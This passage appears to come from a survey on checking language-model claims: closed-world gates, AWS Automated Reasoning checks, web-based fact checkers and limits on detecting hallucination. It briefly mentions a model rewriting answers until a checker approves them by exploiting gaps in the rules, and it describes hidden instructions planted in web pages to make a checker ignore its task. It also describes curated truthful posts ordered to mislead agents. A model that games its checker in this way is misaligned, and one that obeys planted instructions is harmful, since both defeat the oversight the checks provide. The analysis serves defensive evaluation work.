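| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Mixed claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% | 91.6% | 82.3% |
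| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 85.1% | 73.4% |

Across all three tests, the drop from ordinary to mixed claims ranged from 2 points, for GPT-5.4 on tables, to 27 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. With about 200 claims per test, the smallest drops could be due to chance, but all 24 comparisons showed a drop.

The models that rejected the most mixed claims were not always better at reading the evidence. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83% of the mixed claims but also 47% of the true ones. Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that it was stricter in general. Stricter instructions moved Gemini 3.0 Flash's results toward Claude's but also made it reject more true claims. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of this kind also made it reject more claims without improving its reasoning.

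Another experiment tested where the models go wrong. Giving them the five relevant facts made no consistent difference, so they were not simply failing to find the evidence. Adding statements that combine the facts helped, and adding the conclusions as well brought the models close to a perfect score on trials and tables. The models could follow the combined reasoning when given it, but often failed to produce it themselves.

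A matcher that compares whole sentences can make the same error. One remedy is to have program code enforce the check on every part of the claim, either by splitting the claim and requiring a match for each piece or by translating it into formal logic. In the trial example, "open to women of any ethnic background" would become a separate claim, and the list would contradict it. This works only if the extractor keeps that condition.

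### True statements arranged into a false account

Splitting a text into parts creates another problem, because a text can be misleading even if every part is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, illustrate this with a story about a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike was violent, Amy left him, and later she went out with John. A second version uses the same statements but puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. A checker that looks up each statement separately will accept both versions.

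They built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 source texts, which are transcripts of television series and passages from books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split every summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the last. This gave four false summaries per source, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order:

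degree of shuffling = reversed pairs / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A summary with ten events has 45 pairs of events. The easiest false version would reverse 36 to 40 of these pairs, and the hardest only three to six. Annotators reviewed 200 of the false summaries and found that at least 96% at each difficulty level changed the meaning, while at least 98% left the individual events intact.

Each checker scored how well a summary agreed with its source. The table gives the probability that a correct summary scored higher than a false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

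| Checker | What it compares | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FactScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single facts and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

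FactScore, which splits a text into the smallest pieces, did no better than guessing. The same model did clearly better when it read the text as a whole, though still badly. DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It separates events from descriptions that have no place in time, checks each one, and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

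*E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, *O* is 1 minus the degree of shuffling, and α is the share of facts that are events. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but a quarter of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, whereas a checker that ignored order would give it 1.

In the test, DoveScore scored about 15 points higher than FactScore but only one point higher than the plain whole-text comparison. Its weak point is that it relies on a language model to work out the order of events in both texts. All the models in the test were small or are now old, and stronger ones may do much better. A language model wrote the false summaries, all in English and about fictional stories, so they may not mislead in the same ways people do.

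People can use the same technique on purpose. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies feeds of accurate posts that someone has selected and ordered to lead an AI agent to a false conclusion.

For a closed-world checker, "the outing came before the violence" is an additional claim, even if no sentence in the text states it. If the list stores dates, the extractor can output the implied order as a separate claim, and code can compare it with the dates. This check would catch the second version of Amy's story, but not a text that gives the events in the right order and wrongly implies that one caused the next.

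## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: written rules in place of listed facts

A company's chatbot often makes claims about one person's situation, such as "you can take parental leave". A short rule can cover every combination of circumstances, which no list of facts could do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks that uses such rules. It translates a company's policy document into logical rules and the chatbot's answer into the same logic. A solver, a program that works out what a set of formulas implies, then tests the answer against the rules. The system can therefore confirm a claim that nobody has written down, which the knowledge-graph gate can't do because it only looks claims up.

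### Turning a policy into rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how AWS built the system. The system splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and rules. A variable might record whether an employee works full-time or how many months they have worked. If a rule has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines all the rules. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

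The logic handles numbers, categories and true-or-false conditions, so it suits policies with definite criteria. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a sentence too vague to translate well.

The company can review the rules in plain English, write test questions, and look at situations that the rules allow. AWS provides a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced a tool that finds the changes a policy needs to pass the company's tests. Passing the tests shows only that the rules handle the cases tested.

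### The seven verdicts

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises, which are the circumstances described, and claims, which are what the answer asserts about them. The solver tests each claim separately. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When the system returns it | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
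| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | True under the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | False under the rules |
| Satisfiable | They imply neither | Open |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other, or the rules conflict | Open |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | Open |
| No translations | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | Open |
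| Too complex | The text or the reasoning exceeds the processing limits | Open |

The solver tests for Impossible before Invalid or Valid, because every claim follows from a contradiction.

None of these verdicts is closed-world in Reiter's sense. A claim is Invalid only if the rules exclude it, and a claim they neither support nor exclude is Satisfiable. A company that wants a closed-world policy can write it into the rules, or it can create a closed-world gate by showing users only Valid answers. The checks only return a verdict and an explanation, so the company's application has to do any blocking.

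### One leave policy, written three ways

AWS's documentation often uses a parental leave policy as its example. Suppose an employee writes that they work full-time and have been at the company for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The premises are "full-time" and "18 months", and the claim is "eligible". The policy has one rule:

full-time and more than 12 months → eligible

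The claim follows, so the verdict is Valid. But if the employee has been there for only three months, the verdict on the same reply is Satisfiable, because the rule grants leave after 12 months without denying it to anybody else. In a similar case in AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the system presents an eligible employee with three months' service as a possible situation, and the guide advises the reviewer to reject it.

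To make the reply Invalid, the company needs a second rule, which AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* also gives:

full-time and 12 months or less → not eligible

This closes the policy only for full-time employees, much like a local closed-world declaration. To close it for everyone, the company would have to state that employees are eligible if *and only if* they work full-time and have been there for more than 12 months. Clark made the same change in his completed database. The table shows the verdict on the reply "you are eligible" under each version.

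| Employee's description | First rule only | Both rules | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Full-time, 3 months | Satisfiable | Invalid | Invalid |
| Part-time, 18 months | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| 18 months, hours not stated | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

The last row stays open because the solver does not treat an unstated premise as false. A solver using negation as failure would find no record of full-time work and reject the reply.

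A Satisfiable result does not mean that an answer is probably right. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges a low-season fee of $37.50, with a 40% discount for seniors, a $10 processing fee and a 10% tax. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to get in, and the chatbot answers no. The total is normally $35.75, but visitors can buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Although using credits cuts the discount to 25%, credits covering $15 of admission lower the total to about $35.34. The senior can therefore get in, and most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong. The solver returns Satisfiable because nobody stated whether the senior would use credits. It also shows one case with credits and one without, which a developer can use to correct the answer. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer to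 be valid.

A company using the checks has to write each exception into the general rule. Ryanair's refund policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions elsewhere, such as being denied boarding. A human reader lets the exception override the general rule, but the solver applies all rules at once. The two rules therefore conflict, and a correct answer about denied boarding came back as Impossible.

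### When the translations disagree

The solver never sees the original text, so a mistranslated answer can get a confident verdict on a claim that nobody made. To reduce this risk, the system has several language models, three in An and colleagues' tests, translate the same exchange independently. The solver then compares their formulas. For premises *P* and a claim *C*:

confidence = translations that imply "if *P*, then *C*" / all translations

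A translation that contradicts *P* does not count in the numerator. In the paper's default setting, all three translations must agree before the system gives a verdict on the claim.

Suppose an employee mentions "two years" of service, and the policy counts in months. If two models translate this as 24 and the third as 2, the reply "you are eligible" is Valid with 24 and Invalid with 2. At least one translation is wrong, but the rules don't determine which. The system returns Translation ambiguous, with both readings and a situation in which they differ. The company can then ask the user what they meant or describe the variable more clearly.

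All three models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a translation is correct. Comparing formulas still catches more mistakes than comparing verdicts would, because a wrong translation can leave the solver's verdict unchanged. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents, cites work on this problem. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test, which translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried it on two Texas legal codes.

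### What the 99% figure measures

AWS announced the general release in August 2025 in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, which gives no data or definition for the 99% figure. AWS's later *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to unambiguous translations. The closest published result is the 99.4% "soundness" in An and colleagues' paper, which is a quite different measure from accuracy.

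The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that a checker should not confirm, mostly by changing or removing conditions. They ran each one three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had reviewed. The system approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones:

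soundness = 1 − wrong answers approved / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

share of approved answers that were correct = 169/179 ≈ 94.4%

share of correct answers approved = 169/1,131 ≈ 14.9%

The system therefore failed to confirm about 85% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers it classified correctly, was 42.4%. A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention.

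| Checker | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 2.5% | 93.2% |
| AWS, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Language model as judge, three votes, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 5.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |
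| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 21.1% | 89.2% |

Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved almost four times as many correct answers as the strictest AWS setting, and its approvals were nearly as reliable. Much of the AWS system's advantage in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers. The difference in reliability is also uncertain, because the 10 wrong approvals may come from as few as four test answers, each run three times.

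Any checker's approvals become less reliable when the chatbot is wrong more often. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were correct, a checker with these error rates would approve about 15 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, yet its soundness would still be above 98%.

An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval in finance or healthcare does more harm than a delay. A company can send an unconfirmed answer to an employee or have the chatbot revise it. In this test, 89% of the answers would have needed one or the other, so the value of the checks depends heavily on how well revision works. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. But the system itself judged those answers, so the increase does not show that they were correct.

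In a separate experiment, the researchers had other checkers judge the revised ConditionalQA answers. The published scores imply that a unanimous panel of language models rejected about 43% of the answers the AWS system had approved, and that another checker rejected about 26%. The panel also rejects most correct answers, so the true error rate is probably well below 43%. But revision may make approvals less reliable, because a model that keeps rewriting an answer until it passes can exploit a gap in the rules or a weakness in the translation.

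For the Ryanair policy, several hours of human review of the rules raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the test questions while revising the rules.

No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of the checks, and AWS has not released its expanded version of ConditionalQA. An and colleagues note that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

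### What the solver cannot guarantee

The solver guarantees the inference, so if the translation is faithful and the rules are right, a Valid claim is true and an Invalid one is false. The earlier limit on false acceptances still applies, with translation errors replacing extraction and matching errors, and wrong rules replacing wrong entries.

A rule can be wrong from the start. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, the comment above an example rule describes employees with "12+ months" of service, but the rule requires more than 12. If the company also adds a rule that denies leave at 12 months or less, the system will reject a correct answer to an employee with exactly 12 months. The same guide warns that a language model used to tidy up the source document can invent rules or drop exceptions.

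Correcting a policy can also make its rules conflict. In one AWS example, the policy grants leave to anybody with six months' service, so the checks wrongly confirm that a part-time employee with eight months' service is eligible. If the company only adds a rule that excludes part-time employees, the two rules conflict and the verdict becomes Impossible. To avoid this, the company must limit the original rule to full-time employees.

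Rules also go out of date. A company usually deploys a fixed version of its policy, which does not change when somebody edits the handbook. If the company shortens the required service from 12 months to six, the system will still apply the old rules. It will reject a correct "yes" to a full-time employee with eight months of service and confirm an incorrect "no", supplying a proof for both verdicts.

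A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the checks may find the claim valid. They will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so an application should check that list before showing a Valid answer.

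AWS now applies automated reasoning to actions as well as answers. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that blocks an AI agent's tool calls, such as requests to other software, if they violate a company's policies. A tool call already has a fixed format, so checking one should depend less on translating prose, but the rules still have to be right.

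## Checking claims against the open web

Amazon's checker can confirm or reject a claim only if someone has written rules about the subject. An open-world checker doesn't need rules or a list prepared in advance, because it searches for evidence after receiving the claim. It can check a statement about an obscure river or a law passed last week if someone has published the relevant facts and the search finds them.

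### How a web check works

Most of these checkers follow four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Write one or more search queries for each claim.
3. Collect evidence, either the short extracts in the search results or the full pages.
4. Compare each claim with the evidence and judge it supported, refuted or undecided.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives exact rules for the last step. It divides the claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" into three parts: that he founded the company, when, and where. The claim is "supported" if the search results back all three parts and contradict none. It is "refuted" if a result contradicts any part, for example by giving a different year. It is "undecided" if no result covers one of the parts, or if some results support a part and others contradict it.

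Under these rules, a lack of evidence does not count against a claim. However, several well-known systems combine "refuted" and "undecided" into a single verdict, "unsupported", so their scores still follow the closed-world rule.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used Wikipedia as their only source. They asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people and split the answers into short statements, each with one piece of information. Human annotators then judged whether Wikipedia supported each relevant statement. The FActScore, the share of these statements that Wikipedia supports, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity's chatbot, which searches the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

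Because human labelling cost $4 per biography, the researchers also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each statement is true. The best variant for each chatbot came within two percentage points of the human score. Statements wrongly marked true offset those wrongly marked false in that score, so fewer than 98% of the individual verdicts may have been right.

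With only two labels, a statement that Wikipedia omits can get the same verdict as one it contradicts. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported statements. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the statement. Rejecting another seven required reading the whole page, often because a fact was missing. For example, Perplexity listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's films, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Rejecting that claim is a closed-world inference, and it is sound only if at least one of the two pages is complete on this point.

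In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Their system, SAFE, rewrites each statement so that it makes sense on its own, checks whether it is relevant, sends up to five search queries and gives a verdict. On about 16,000 statements from the FActScore biographies, SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as human labelling.

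Song and colleagues found that both systems extract too much, including opinions and trivial statements. From one text, SAFE extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, and that it is one of the best such museums. Overlapping claims give one part of a text too much weight in the score. VeriScore, their own system, extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm. It uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what words such as "he" refer to. It then uses each claim as a search query and collects up to ten results.

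Three raters compared the two systems' claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). Song and colleagues then scored 16 models on six kinds of writing. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5, and the best open model, Mixtral 8x22B, averaged 58.5. The models ranked differently on different kinds of writing, so a test on biographies alone is a poor guide to their accuracy on other kinds.

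### How undecided claims change the score

To test the last step, Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results. The annotators found 176 supported, 9 refuted and 135 undecided. The same verdicts can give very different scores:

| Treatment of undecided claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as false | 176 / 320 | 55.0% |
| Left out | 176 / (176 + 9) | 95.1% |
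| Counted as true | (176 + 135) / 320 | 97.2% |
| Reported separately | Each count / 320 | 55.0% supported, 2.8% refuted, 42.2% undecided |

Counting undecided claims as false penalises a model for writing about poorly documented subjects. Leaving them out can inflate the score when the search is weak. For example, a checker that settled only the 20 easiest claims and found them all supported would report 100%. Reporting undecided claims separately avoids both problems and shows how much of the text the checker could not settle.

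For many of the undecided claims, there was no direct evidence of how their parts were connected. Search results might confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that people regarded him as a great martial artist, but not that the win "solidified" his reputation. Other claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed review in a medical journal.

VeriScore's published scores count undecided claims as unsupported. The researchers merged the two classes because so few claims were refuted, and because the language models they tried as judges did worse with three labels. The score also rewards answers for containing enough supported claims. If an answer has *C* claims, *S* of them supported, and *K* is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that kind of prompt, then:

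precision *P* = *S* / *C*

recall *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose *K* is 24 and an answer has 20 claims, 12 of them supported. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.50 and its score about 0.55. If the model adds ten claims, five of them supported, precision falls to 0.57 but the score rises to 0.63, even though the answer now has 13 unsupported claims instead of eight. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this score as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the check.

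### Newer systems

Later systems are designed to search less, because checking each claim separately often retrieves the same pages repeatedly. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and judges all the claims in a text together, using evidence gathered sentence by sentence. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which skips the search for claims the model is confident about and reads longer passages than the extracts in search results. FIRE checks one claim at a time and stops searching once it can judge the claim.

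*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) trains a model to manage the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the evidence and uses it to judge every claim in the group.

The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a test with 6,954 human-labelled claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this test and one other.

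| System | Searches per text | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9% |
| FActScore, run with web search | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2% |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The rates cover only claims that the researchers could match to one on the human list, so they leave out anything the extractor missed. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 without search than any of the five older systems did with search. Most of those systems ran on GPT-4.1, a much older model, so the table doesn't separate the effect of searching from the strength of the model.

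EAVer's confidence is an imperfect guide to when it should search. On the other test, it correctly judged 85% of its high-confidence claims, 67% of its medium-confidence ones and 80% of its low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims that seem familiar lead to vague queries. For instance, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

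Other systems decide what to do next after every result. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose between searching again, opening a page and giving a verdict. The model has four verdicts because it separates conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence. The insufficient-evidence verdict was hard to teach because its training signal shrank almost to zero until the researchers gave those examples extra weight.

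OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy on six sets of claims, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 using its own web search. The lead comes from the three sets whose training claims OpenFC had learned from, where it averaged 84.1% and GPT-5.4 averaged 73.8%. On the other three sets, the two systems scored almost the same, at 56.7% and 56.1%.

Checking claims in long research reports takes more reading. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches again. On the researchers' own test, its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's.

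### The same claims with different sources

Opening the search to the web does not always improve the verdicts. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) compared several sources on existing sets of claims. Google Search was often a reasonable default, but more specialised sources did better on half of the tasks. The system rarely confused supported claims with refuted ones. When the source lacked the relevant facts, the system usually labelled the claim unverifiable.

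*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) checked health claims against PubMed, Wikipedia and Google, keeping the rest of the system the same. PubMed worked better for specialised biomedical claims and Wikipedia for everyday health questions.

*LLMpedia* compares Wikipedia with a selection of other websites. For a set of 1,000 model-written articles on very well-known subjects, the results were:

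| Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Selected websites, without Wikipedia | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

The paper reports averages, not how many individual verdicts changed. If both checks covered the same claims, at least 9.7% of the verdicts must have changed, and more if some changed in the other direction. Nearly all of the net change was from "supported" to "undecided". A system that treats undecided claims as false would therefore reject about ten percentage points more of the same text using the websites than using Wikipedia, although the websites refuted no more of it.

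Wang and colleagues compared checking claims from a model's memory with checking them through web search. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53.4% to 77.0% on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, a collection based on the work of fact-checking organisations. Accuracy stayed at 79.3% on a set of scientific claims and fell from 61.5% to 55.9% on HealthFC, a set of health claims.

Part of the gain on AVeriTeC may come from finding already published answers. In their tests of OpenFC, Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites and removed pages that were undated or newer than the claim. GPT-5.4's built-in search did not go through those filters. Finding an earlier fact-check is useful to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, but it shows little about how well the checker would handle a new claim.

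Labels based on a closed collection can also mislead when researchers use them to test a web checker. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, "no information" means that a particular collection of abstracts has no evidence on the claim, but the web may well have some. Wang and colleagues therefore left claims with that label out of their tests.

### Contradictory, copied and planted evidence

A web search can return pages that disagree. This affected seven of 320 claims (2.2%) in Song and colleagues' sample. Disagreement is more common for disputed claims. In AVeriTeC's training data, 196 of 3,068 claims (6.4%) are labeled as having conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. A checker that stops at the first supporting page will accept some of these claims without finding the opposing evidence.

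Agreement between pages can mislead too. Suppose that each of three pages has a 10% chance of containing a certain error. If the writers worked independently, the chance that all three contain it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two copied the third, the chance is 10%. A checker that counts pages can't distinguish these cases unless it traces where each page got its information.

Min and colleagues found an error that had spread from Wikipedia to Perplexity's chatbot. A Wikipedia article said that the film *Kick* had won its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, "various" awards for a debut director, and cited a news article that did not support this. A table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one such award. If somebody published the chatbot's answer, a later search could find the error on two sites, both of which got it from the same Wikipedia sentence.

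AI-written reference sites make such copying easier. *LLMpedia* examines Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopaedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grokipedia's wording scored 0.49 for similarity to Wikipedia's on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims and 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's. The researchers suspect that Grokipedia rewrites retrieved text, but xAI has not disclosed its method. If they are right, a Grokipedia page that agrees with Wikipedia adds little independent support, and it can introduce errors of its own. A checker could also confirm a model's mistake with a page that a similar model wrote.

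People can also plant material for a checker to find, including hidden instructions meant to make the model ignore its task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well models resist known attacks of this kind in search results and the output of other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.423 for GPT-5.1, but some attacks still succeed.

These scores do not measure resistance to an ordinary page that contains a false statement and no instructions. Such a page is harder to filter out because it looks like any other evidence. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, one outdated passage more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, which gives some idea of the danger. But the test used older models and passages that had once been true, so the effect of a deliberate falsehood on a current model could be larger or smaller.

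### Lists of trusted websites

A developer can reduce these risks by searching only chosen websites. The developer then lists sources instead of entering each fact by hand, and can leave a claim undecided if there is no evidence. *LLMpedia* uses 133 sites, including encyclopaedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies, each with a quality score. It searches for each subject's name and takes up to three of the highest-rated pages. It blocks Wikipedia and copies of it so that Wikipedia is not used to confirm itself.

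Using these sites for subjects without a Wikipedia article raises the share of supported claims in the paper's random sample from about 39% to about 57%, with each article weighted equally.

But a list of websites also has gaps. For 28% of the subjects missing from Wikipedia, none of the 133 sites had a usable page. The researchers acknowledge that strict filtering may favour well-documented subjects. A village's history might appear only on a local society's website, and a checker that excludes that site would leave true claims about the village undecided. If the system blocks undecided claims, the user loses those true claims, just as with a closed list of facts.

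Filtering by date has a similar drawback. OpenFC's rule against undated pages keeps out material written after the claim, but it also removes older pages that have no date.

Vladika and Matthes' results suggest that the best list of sites depends on the subject. A medical checker might search PubMed first, while a general one could start with encyclopaedias and news agencies. If those sites have nothing, the checker can search the rest of the web and label what it finds as weaker evidence, as Hallucinator does for references. The label helps users avoid mistaking an unknown website for a trusted one.

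### Error rates without a fixed limit

The earlier limit on false acceptances also applies to a web check, with wrong pages in place of wrong entries. The owner of a list can freeze it and sample its entries, but the pages a web checker uses depend on the query, the search engine and the day.

A developer can check a sample of accepted claims by hand to estimate what share are false. If 10 of 200 are false, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 9%. The estimate applies to that mix of claims at that time. It can become too low if users start asking about more obscure subjects, the search engine changes its ranking, or somebody plants false pages.

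The hand check can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check research reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims were unsupported, so anyone who rejected every test claim would have scored 80%. The specialists must have accepted at least 24% of the unsupported ones.

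Specialists did much better when they reviewed an argument than when they checked a claim from scratch. In each round, an AI checker that disagreed with the current label had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. Developers who measure a web checker against expert labels should therefore keep the reasons for each label and allow corrections.

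None of these measurements puts a fixed limit on how many fabricated claims pass the check. An outsider can publish a page that supports an invented claim, just as an attacker can register an invented package name, and the page does not have to go through a registry before a search engine finds it. An empty search also does not prove that the model invented the claim, because the evidence may be offline, behind a paywall or in a language the checker did not search. A careful system stores the queries, the pages and the date with each verdict, so a person can repeat the check when new evidence appears.

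## What can be proved about detecting fabrication

Proofs can give firmer results than hand checks, as long as their assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that, except in special cases, no program can reliably detect false output if it is given only true examples. They have also described a system that never produces false output, and a method that lets a developer choose how often an answer may contain an error. This research uses "hallucination" for any false or unsupported statement, so its results cover ordinary mistakes as well as fabrications.

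### The detection game

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe detection as a game. It starts with a collection of possible worlds, each of which is the set of statements true in it. The collection may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that the worlds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An adversary secretly picks one world, *K*, as the real one. The adversary also picks a set *G* containing everything a language model might output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement that is not in *K*.

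At each step, the adversary shows the detector a statement from *K*, and every statement in *K* has to appear eventually. The detector can check whether particular statements are in *G*. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct after some finite number of steps. The guess is about the model as a whole, so the detector never has to identify which statements are false.

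Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers in place of statements. World 1 contains all positive whole numbers, world 2 the even numbers, world 3 the multiples of 3, and so on. If the real world is world 2, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

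The paper mistakenly states that no detector can succeed on this collection. Each world consists of the multiples of its smallest number, and the adversary has to show that number at some point. A detector can therefore guess the world from the smallest number shown so far. If the world is the even numbers, the guess is right once 2 has appeared and never changes after that, so the detector only has to look for odd numbers in the model's output. The mistake does not affect the paper's theorems.

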